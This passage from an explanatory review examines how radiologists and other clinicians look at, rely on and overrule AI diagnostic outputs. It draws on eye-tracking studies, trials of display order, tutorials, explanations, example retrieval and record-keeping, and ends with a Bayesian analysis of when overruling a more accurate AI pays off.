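Only the differences in coverage and time on the cancer were statistically significant. The radiologists' accuracy also improved. The area under the curve, which is the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy examination, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

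Without AI, readers' eyes already reached the cancer within a few seconds, and the marks did not bring them there any sooner. Readers apparently switched the marks on partway through, since the researchers compared coverage before and after that moment. The benefit seems to have come from looking longer at something their eyes had already passed over, which could have prevented recognition and decision errors more than search errors. Gommers told RSNA that high scores prompted a second, more careful look, while low scores probably reassured readers and helped them move on.

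Whether this narrowing helps depends on where the cancer is. A reader who spends an extra second on the spot the AI has marked, and skips some normal tissue, has used the time well if that spot is the cancer. But if the AI has marked a harmless spot in one breast and missed a cancer in the other, the same reader has taken attention away from the cancer. The length and number of fixations would not distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in the AI's accuracy. *The message matters* describes the same pattern in research on computer prompts, where people miss fewer cancers when the prompt is right, but more than they would without a prompt when it fails to mark the cancer.

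Average results can therefore improve while readers get worse at catching the AI's misses. Two quantities matter: how many percentage points of sensitivity readers gain on the cancers the AI marks, and how many they lose on those it misses. The gain and loss cancel out when

share of cancers the AI misses = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose the loss is 32 points, as in Nottingham, and the gain is 7 points, an invented figure. The break-even share is then 7 ÷ 39, or about 18%. With an AI that misses 10 of every 100 cancers, readers would find about 6 more of the marked cancers and 3 fewer of the unmarked ones than if they had read alone. That is a net gain, but it makes readers a weaker safeguard against the AI's misses.

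Gommers acknowledges that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. But the radiologists in the study missed 18% of the cancers when reading alone, and an AI that did only as well would miss enough to cancel the gain in the example above. As in Milan, half of the examinations showed cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, noted in a comment on the study that people miss more as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), so misses may be more common in ordinary screening.

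### Three readers with the same AI

Averages also hide large differences between readers. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules on 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes drawn around suspected nodules and, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers made up the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures. The arrows in the table run from results without boxes to results with them. The last two rows give medians for only the X-rays with a correctly marked nodule.

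| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outputs adopted | 71.4% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| Correct when the AI marked the nodule (96 images) | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| Correct when the AI missed the nodule (12 images) | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| Correct when the AI rightly marked nothing (48 images) | 94% → 73% | 65% → 98% | 96% → 88% |
| Correct when the AI marked a healthy lung (12 images) | 100% → 92% | 58% → 17% | 100% → 83% |
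| Reading time | 10.2 → 14.6 s | 4.4 → 5.2 s | 8.6 → 13.2 s |
| Share of the lungs covered | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |

The adoption rates in the first row cover 168 images and exclude 12 on which the AI made both kinds of error. The AI was right on 144 of the 168, so a perfect reader would have adopted 86% of its outputs. Radiologist 2 adopted outputs at well above that rate, including 17 of the 24 wrong ones, compared with 5 for Radiologist 1 and 6 for Radiologist 3. But the other two also rejected more correct outputs than Radiologist 2 did. Radiologist 1 rejected about a fifth of them and became worse at identifying healthy lungs as healthy.

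A department that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that one of its readers was adding very little to the AI. With the boxes, all three radiologists improved, judging 79%, 81% and 82% of all 180 images correctly. Radiologist 2 ended with a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost exactly the figures built into the AI.

Seniority is unlikely to explain why Radiologist 2 relied most on the AI. The radiologists had 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, and if they are numbered in that order, Radiologist 2 was in the middle. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader without the boxes, at 4.4 seconds per image, so the brief looks were partly habit. The number of images this reader judged correctly alone but incorrectly with the AI is better evidence of the AI's influence.

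An earlier version of the paper, by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), gives the gaze measures for other kinds of image. Its session labels are reversed compared with the main results. With the labels corrected, the measures suggest that Radiologist 2 searched healthy, unmarked lungs much less when the AI was on. The path of the eyes across the image shrank by more than half, and coverage fell from 58% to 51%. The other two radiologists searched such images more widely with the AI on. On the eight usable images where the AI had missed a nodule, Radiologist 2 also searched more widely, but still got most of them wrong. With so few images this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a wider search leads to a better decision.

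Across the three readers, the boxes were associated with longer readings and about 10 percentage points more coverage of the lungs on the correctly marked images. Gommers and colleagues found the opposite change in coverage. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that AI may affect search differently in different kinds of image. The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. The readers always saw the boxes first and may have been quicker the second time because they knew the task. The coverage figures are not comparable because Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each fixation, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze crossed.

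### Novices and experts

Experience may affect how consistently readers follow their usual search pattern, even if it did not determine who trusted the boxes. Belde, Kapaj and Fabrikant tracked six novice radiology residents and six expert chest radiologists as they read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after AI assistance. The AI showed marks and confidence scores.

The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which the reader's eyes visited them. They then counted the squares they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another, adjusting for length. If a reader's eyes visited squares A, B, C and D on one image and A, B, F and D on the next, replacing one of the four squares would make the sequences match, so the difference is 0.25. A reader who follows the same routine on every image has small differences.

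The novices' sequences became much less alike when they used the AI, and stayed that way after it was removed. The experts' sequences did not change significantly. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI may disrupt the search habits that trainees are still building. The lasting effect is more worrying than the disruption during AI use, some of which is unavoidable because readers have to leave their usual route to inspect marks that appear in different places on each X-ray. An irregular search is not necessarily a poor one, though, since a regular search can miss the same area every time. The study included only six experts, so it may also have been too small to detect a modest change in their behaviour.

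### Results that are already filled in

The bone-age radiologists at Urbanside found the AI's answer already in their report. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement for chest X-rays from intensive care. Eight readers, from medical students to residents several years into their training, each reported on 35 images in three ways: in their own words, by completing an empty template, and by correcting a template the AI had filled in. The findings they reported on included an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, but not cancer.

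| | Own words | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Saccades on the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Time looking at the report | 11 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Agreement with experts (1 = perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Most of the drop from 205 saccades to 97 came with the empty template rather than the AI. None of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the empty and AI-filled templates. But with eight readers, the study could have missed a real reduction. The readers had also heard that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

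The AI alone scored 0.81 for agreement with the experts, higher than the readers who changed its answers. Khoobi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers engaged critically with the template. It does show that readers used their own judgment rather than just copying the template, but on balance their changes moved the reports further from the experts' view, so they were not an effective check on the AI. They might have looked carefully at the image each time and still been wrong to overrule the template.

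### When readers can switch the AI on and off

In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues had dentists examine X-rays for tooth decay, some with AI available and some without. When AI was available, the dentists could choose when to see its findings. All of them used it, but on average they first turned it on about 44% of the way through an image and kept it on for only 24% of their viewing time. Many therefore looked at the teeth for some time before seeing the AI's findings, although the timing varied widely.

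Having AI available barely affected the dentists' fixation rate (2.21 per second with it, 2.16 without) or the typical length of a fixation, but it changed where they looked. With AI, they spent 5.5 seconds on the menus, lists and other parts of the screen around the X-ray, up from 2.3 seconds, and their eyes moved between the X-ray and the AI's list of findings about seven times as often. These changes would not show up in the rate or length of fixations, the two measures reported from Nottingham.

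These back-and-forth movements are about the closest eye tracking comes to recording a comparison between the AI output and the image, but their purpose still has to be inferred. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025), which presents a method for inferring what a radiologist is looking for, acknowledges that eye-movement data do not show intention directly. A dentist who looks from the list to a tooth and back may be checking whether the AI is right, or may only be finding out which tooth it means.

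## Trials of ways to make readers inspect

Researchers have tried to make readers check AI output by changing when it appears, what readers learn about the tool, what explanation comes with it, which other images appear beside it, and whether the hospital keeps it on record. Each change should give readers a reason to look at the image again or remove a reason not to. But almost all the trials measured readers' final answers, not where they looked, so an improvement could come from a closer look, better advice or distrust of the AI. Most of the trials also date from 2022 to 2024 and used AI that was either fictitious or older than today's tools.

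### Deciding before seeing the AI output

A reader who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should prevent this, and a disagreement with the AI could then prompt a second look. But readers can also anchor on their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why people rarely reverse a decision, including the work they have already put into it and the mental effort of reopening a finished case.

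A trial with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, compared two orders of showing AI results. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight entered their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's results and could revise their answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence from 0% to 100% and put a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or higher.

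Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who first made their own decision reported 65%. The gap was 2 points for findings that needed immediate care and 11 points for the rest, so the AI seems to have had more influence where a mistake was less serious.

A comparison just above and below the 60% threshold shows that the flag had an effect beyond that of the confidence figure. The table gives the share of findings that radiologists reported as present.

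| AI confidence | AI seen at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Across the threshold, reports rose by 15 points among radiologists who decided first and by 28 points in the other group. Those who decided first had given nearly all their answers before they saw a flag, so their rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the groups is a rough measure of the flag's influence. A mammography score that becomes visible when it moves from 9 to 10 could have a similar effect.

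Having radiologists decide before seeing the AI's results weakened that pull mainly because they then made little use of the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, and often spent little time on its results. They seem to have dismissed the results more than reflected on them. But some may have rechecked the image and been right to keep their answer, since only about half of the AI's flags matched the majority verdict of the experts who had labelled the X-rays.

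The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. On the findings with the most reliable labels, radiologists who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, the two groups scored 90% and 91%, while the AI alone scored 94%.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output did not measurably slow radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, which could hide a difference. Radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the AI at once. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. Showing the AI early may therefore have made some disagreements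 more productive, though a few radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

The Milan experiment later tested the same choice, and its readers gave up correct first judgments much more readily. This may be because the tasks differed. In Milan, the wrong suggestion was only one category away, so adopting it may have felt like a minor correction. To change a judgment, a veterinary radiologist had to go back to one of 33 answers and reverse it.

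Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output immediately but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with it on a critical finding. This would make agreeing easier than disagreeing, even when the AI is wrong. Asking radiologists to record one observation from the image before they agree or disagree would be fairer but would add work to every case. In the earlier research they review, delaying AI output or showing it only on request reduced reliance on it and improved performance, but took extra time.

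### Teaching readers how the tool fails

Readers who know where a tool tends to fail should know when to inspect the image more closely. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, tested two tutorials on 20 radiologists, three of them still in training, from seven Dutch hospitals. Both tutorials used three CT scans to explain what the AI could do and where it went wrong, with examples of obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Unlike the informative tutorial, the reflective one also had four questions about the AI's abilities and limits, with feedback on each answer.

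Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. The AI marked nodules, labelled each one benign or malignant, and gave a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Even a "malignant" label with high confidence meant only a 38% chance that the nodule was cancer.

The tutorials raised the average score on 11 questions testing understanding of the AI from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the two versions. Using the AI on seven scans did not raise the score further. Trust did not change significantly after either tutorial.

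The reflective tutorial had no detectable effect on behaviour. Across both groups, radiologists changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI output, their estimate of the cancer risk in 32, and their follow-up advice in 12. Most of these changes were toward more nodules, higher risk and earlier follow-up. Seven of the 12 changes in follow-up advice corrected a wrong answer, and one made a right answer wrong.

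Every radiologist had a tutorial, so the trial cannot show whether training affects behaviour at all. The four extra questions made no visible difference, but with only ten radiologists per tutorial, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Ewals and colleagues had planned it to detect a gap as large as 30% versus 10% in the use of AI recommendations.

The questions may also have prompted the wrong kind of reflection because they were about the AI in general, not the scan in front of the reader. In the COPD experiment, physicians with strong general beliefs about the AI often decided without rechecking the data, and a lesson on typical errors could give readers more such beliefs. To encourage inspection, trainers might instead give readers a scan with a wrong score and ask them to find the evidence against it. The review *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted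 chest radiograph interpretation* recommends teaching with real examples of an AI's successes and errors, which would suit these exercises. Another approach is to give readers feedback on their own performance, which researchers have tried in prostate MRI.

In the Dutch trial, the best sign of checking came from the half of the radiologists who also saw a description of each nodule's size, density, edge and location. Their trust in the AI fell as they worked through the scans. Some had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions received different cancer predictions, which they could have discovered only by comparing cases, although they may have compared the descriptions and not the images. Participants believed the descriptions came from the AI, but two expert radiologists had written them. The inconsistency was therefore real, but it was little evidence of how the AI had reached its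 predictions. The radiologists who saw the descriptions did not revise their assessments significantly more or less often than the others.

### Explanations that point at the image

An explanation could help a reader test a score by showing what to check. Developers often hope explanations will also increase trust, but that trust may lead readers to inspect the image less. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher perceived trust.

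A chest X-ray experiment in the United States in 2022 compared two ways of explaining diagnostic advice. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each opened eight X-rays and then saw advice from what they believed was an AI tool. Some participants saw a box marking the region of the X-ray that the advice was based on. Others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray, with a note that the AI had identified the two as similar. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

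| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The box helped physicians use correct advice, but there is no sign that it helped them catch wrong advice, where the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance. In one case, the patient's collarbone was dislocated from the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct advice with a box gave the right diagnosis. Of the 23 whose box came with wrong advice, which suggested a thickened patch on the lining of the lung, only 3 gave the right diagnosis.

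Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as reliance without verification. They may be right, but a box also makes actual checking faster, because the reader does not have to search for the relevant spot.

Paul Yi, one of the researchers, advised radiologists in an RSNA release to "stay mindful of our diagnostic patterns and training". That may not be enough, because the physicians' usefulness ratings for the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, even though one kind influenced them more.

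### Reasoning in words

A newer experiment had more encouraging results for explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning should let a radiologist find the step that conflicts with the image or with medical knowledge.

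The ranges in the last two rows of the table cover both cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
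| Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw little more than a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who read the full reasoning, so most of the reasoning's advantage over a bare answer did not come from helping radiologists reject wrong advice.

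Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps, 5 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 7 when it produced a list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so a benefit from the reasoning itself is plausible but unsettled.

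The list may have failed because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who sees five named possibilities is less likely to think of a sixth. This matters for reflective engagement because a list of alternatives at first seems to be what a careful reader needs.

The chest X-ray experiment and the 2026 study conflict less than they appear to. Neither found that explanations made readers better at rejecting wrong advice than a bare answer did, and the chest X-ray experiment did not test a bare answer. Their results may differ partly because they used different kinds of explanation. A box marks a location but gives no argument, so a reader can confirm that something is there and then adopt the AI's name for it. Written reasoning contains several claims, any of which may seem wrong to a radiologist. Experience may also explain some of the difference. The radiologists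 in the 2026 study had worked in medicine for 13.6 years on average, while the typical participant in the chest X-ray experiment had practised for three.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison with no explanation. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

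When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with the text than with the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists score how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the advice was wrong but the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

Readers can thus spot an error when the explanation is visibly poor, for instance when a map highlights an irrelevant part of the chest. An explanation with accurate details doesn't help them notice the error, as may have happened in the Seoul case of the tumour in the chest wall.

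Explanations also slowed participants down, from 36.0 seconds per X-ray without one to 43.1 seconds with both the map and the text, about 20% longer. Some of the extra time may have gone into reading rather than inspecting the image. Participants preferred the text, even though it misled them most. They also judged the AI with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same model.

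Later research also found that the explanations clinicians prefer don't necessarily protect them from trusting false diagnoses. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box combined with a written report best for clarity, completeness, speed and applicability. Half of the participants still trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

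Explanations sometimes improve the final answer. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain seems to have come from correctly identifying more healthy lungs. Saliency maps were also associated with fewer biased decisions in Milan. But neither result shows whether readers looked at the image more carefully.

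*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancer, which means working out how far it has spread. They said one type of explanation helped them verify individual lesions and notice errors there, but was less useful for judging how the AI had arrived at the overall stage. They most trusted another type, which was closer to clinical reasoning and took more mental effort. Because these are the radiologists' own accounts, they show what kind of checking the explanations made possible, but not how often radiologists did it.

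### Comparing the image with known examples

Another approach gives readers X-rays to compare with the patient's. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows four X-rays for which physicians have confirmed the diagnosis the AI suggests. The reader is meant to recall what the disease looks like and check whether the patient's X-ray shows it. However, the software retrieves the examples, and the reader can answer without comparing them with the patient's X-ray.

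The trial included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options and working with four kinds of support. The AI was right for two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Support | Accuracy on X-rays the AI got right | Accuracy on X-rays the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
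| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples had at most a small advantage over the bare diagnosis, with margins of error of about 12 points either way. They made no difference on the X-rays that the AI got wrong. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians relied on their own expertise in these cases, since they did about as well as without AI. But physicians without AI were right on only 24% of these X-rays, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Physicians could have followed the AI often, making its errors instead of their own.

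The most promising result was for diagnoses that physicians made with little confidence. About 30% of these were correct with the four examples, 15% with the bare diagnosis and 10% with a saliency map. These subgroups are small, though, because each physician saw only three X-rays with each kind of support.

The typical examples in the chest X-ray experiment worked on the same principle, but they did worse than boxes when the AI was right. The rival explanation may account for this, because radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand to imitate a good AI, while the saliency maps in the retrieval trial came from an older neural network. Four examples may also show the range of a disease better than one.

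A weakness of both designs is that every example supports the AI's suggestion. A reader who sees four cases of fluid around the lungs will look for fluid, like the physicians in the COPD experiment who searched only for evidence that the AI was right. Adding examples of the most likely alternative would make the comparison fairer, though the reader would have more images to study. The trial recorded accuracy and confidence, so it is unknown whether physicians actually compared the images.

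### Keeping or deleting the AI result

A radiologist who overrules an AI may worry about how this will look if the patient turns out to have cancer. If the hospital deletes the AI result, no record of the disagreement remains, and the radiologist may feel freer to rely on the image. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with six radiologists but excluded one who had not fully believed the cover story.

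The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied invented AI results of "normal" or "abnormal", 12 of them wrong. They said that the results would stay in the patient's file in two of these sessions but not in the other. In the last session, one of the two in which results would stay on file, a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The table shows the radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

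| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Deleting the result reduced false alarms by 5.5 percentage points and missed cancers by 6.3 points, but only the first reduction was statistically significant. With five radiologists, these differences amount to about two readings out of 40 and one out of 20. Most of the errors caused by wrong results remained even with deletion.

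The box significantly reduced missed cancers, even though X-rays wrongly labelled normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort that they could then put into X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice or growing suspicion of the AI could also explain the improvement. The researchers recorded only the follow-up decision and the radiologists' confidence in it, and neither shows whether anyone searched an unmarked X-ray more thoroughly.

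The result complicates Dratsch's suggestion that accountability protects readers from automation bias. A radiologist who expects to be held accountable for the patient's outcome has a reason to examine the image, but having to answer for each disagreement with the AI is a reason to agree with it. A hospital that keeps AI results therefore risks encouraging agreement unless it also reviews cases in which the reader and the AI agreed and were both wrong.

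Mark Watts, an imaging manager who later founded an AI company, recalls deciding for a group of 19 hospitals, before there was any experiment to guide them, that radiologists would see the software's boxes on mammograms but the archive would not keep them. He now presents the experiment as strong support for deletion, but it included only five radiologists and 12 wrong results, too few to provide strong support. Deletion also has a drawback that the experiment did not measure. Without the original AI output, a hospital that discovers a missed cancer cannot tell whether the software missed it too or the radiologist overruled a correct warning.

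## When a second look improves the decision

A second look at the image may not benefit patients, though researchers who try to encourage it assume that it does. A clinician who looks again may catch the software's error, but may also find a reason to reject a correct score. When the software is more accurate than the clinician, the second outcome could be more common.

### The argument for critical engagement

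In *Critical Engagement*, the ethicists Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) defend the use of transparent AI models in medicine. They call a model transparent if a clinician with ordinary training and resources can find out how it reached its output. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A transparent model lets the clinician see why it made a recommendation.
2. The clinician can judge whether those reasons are good and compare them with their own.
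3. The clinician can then keep or change their judgment for a reason, and may learn something that helps with later patients.
4. Clinicians with better judgment and more knowledge tend to get better results for patients.
5. Other things being equal, better results are a reason to choose one kind of model over another.

They conclude that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent models, though a more accurate opaque model could outweigh it.

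Two hypothetical cases support the middle steps. In one, a doctor plans a treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. In the other, a nurse senses that a patient who is struggling to breathe may be going into cardiac arrest, but cannot say why. The model's output matches this suspicion and highlights the breathing pattern, which the nurse can watch for in future. An opaque model could have led both to the same decisions, but neither would have learned anything.

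For malignancy scores, the first step is the weakest, because a neural network may give a score of 8 without an explanation. Lim and colleagues accept only explanations that closely match how the model works, and they leave open whether anyone can build these for the most accurate models. The third step is also uncertain, because explanations rarely made readers better at rejecting wrong advice in the trials. Readers usually have to engage with the image instead, relying on their own reasons without knowing the basis for the score.

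Lim and colleagues describe the dilemma of a doctor in this position. If she knows that an opaque model is more accurate than doctors but keeps her own plan, she chooses the option with the worse expected outcome. If she defers to the model, she acts against her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. She could also make up an explanation for the model's answer, but she would risk deceiving herself and the patient. A reader who searches a nodule for anything that might have led to a score of 8 comes close to making up such an explanation.

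### Overruling a more accurate tool

When a reader and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the disagreements, and the more accurate of the two is right in more than half of these. If the AI is more accurate, then however carefully a reader inspects the image, they will do worse by always keeping their own answer than by always following the AI. To be more accurate than the AI, the reader has to overrule it selectively, in cases where the reader is more likely to be right.

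This objection applies only to overruling the score, since a reader can examine the image and still decide that the score is the better guide. But people who look tend to believe what they see, so it matters how often they are right when they overrule the score.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight practising radiologists and an AI that looks for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI answered "cancer" or "no cancer" and outlined any suspicious area. Biopsies or surgery had established the correct diagnosis for every test patient.

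In the first study, the radiologists decided alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. At least 30 days later, each received a page comparing their accuracy with the AI's and had to answer a question about it to prove they had read it. They then read a second set of scans, half of them from the first set, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

| | First study (75 patients) | Second study (100 patients) |
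|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% correct | Not measured |
| Radiologists with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |

The AI made the radiologists more accurate, but on average they would have done better by copying its answers. In the first study, this gap was small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists in that study initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They changed their answer in only 37 of these, 29 times for the better and 8 times for the worse. They overruled the AI in the other 144 and were right in 64 of them (44%). When radiologists overruled the AI in the second study, they were right in 61 of 173 readings (35%).

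These totals combine two very different kinds of overruling, as the counts in the paper's appendix make clear.

| Radiologist was right when overruling | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| An AI answer of "cancer" | 48 of 65 (74%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |
| An AI answer of "no cancer" | 16 of 79 (20%) | 15 of 101 (15%) |

The radiologists were fairly good at recognising false alarms and poor at finding cancers that the AI had missed. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy. In the first study, overruling the AI's "no cancer" results found 16 cancers but added 63 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer matters more than about four false alarms. Overruling its "cancer" results avoided 48 false alarms but missed 17 cancers, which is worthwhile only if a missed cancer matters less than about three false alarms.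 No single weighting makes both kinds of overruling worthwhile, and in the second study the two limits were even further apart. If a missed cancer counts as ten false alarms, the radiologists were right to overrule "no cancer", even though four in five of those changes were false alarms, and wrong to overrule "cancer".

Clinicians did get useful information from looking at the image themselves. In the first study, 20% of the AI's "no cancer" answers that they overruled were wrong, compared with 7% of those they accepted. They had apparently seen real signs of cancer, but the signs were too weak to make cancer more likely than not.

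Telling radiologists how their performance compared with the AI's made no measurable difference to their accuracy. On the 50 patients who appeared in both studies, the radiologists with AI were right 65.7% of the time in the first study and 64.7% in the second, against 70.0% for the AI alone. Chen and colleagues also showed the AI's answer earlier in the second study, so the two changes could have offset each other. The radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second. They complained about its performance on poor-quality images and in the transition zone, an inner part of the prostate. They may have been right about these, because a tool that is better on average can still be worse on a recognisable kind of image, and radiologists cannot identify those cases from its overall accuracy.

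Pooling the radiologists' opinions gave no consistent advantage over the AI alone. In the first study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists, each with the AI's help, was right for 55 of 75 patients, compared with 52 for the AI. In the second study, the vote was right for 75 of 100 patients and the AI for 76.

### How much weight the look deserves

Bayes' rule gives the weight that each piece of evidence should have. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a nodule is cancer divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of cancers with the finding divided by the share of harmless nodules with it.

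odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of the score × likelihood ratio of the look

In an invented example, a patient's age, smoking history and nodule size put the probability of cancer at 20%. The software scores the nodule 8, a score it gives to 20% of cancers and 5% of harmless nodules, so the likelihood ratio is 4. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. The clinician then looks at the image and sees spikes, which 60% of cancers and 20% of harmless nodules have. The likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3, a probability of 75%.

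Both ratios are realistic. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT* (Kim, Oke and colleagues, 2022) reports spikes on 80 of 150 cancers and 28 of 150 harmless nodules, a ratio of 2.9. An Optellum score of 8 corresponds to a 64% risk in a population where 30% of nodules are cancer, which implies a ratio of about 4. The ratio was lower, about 2.6, in the Heidelberg sample of Piskorski and colleagues.

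The increase from 50% to 75% could change the patient's treatment. American guidelines recommend a PET scan or a needle biopsy when the risk is between 5% and 65%, and allow doctors to consider a surgical biopsy when it is higher.

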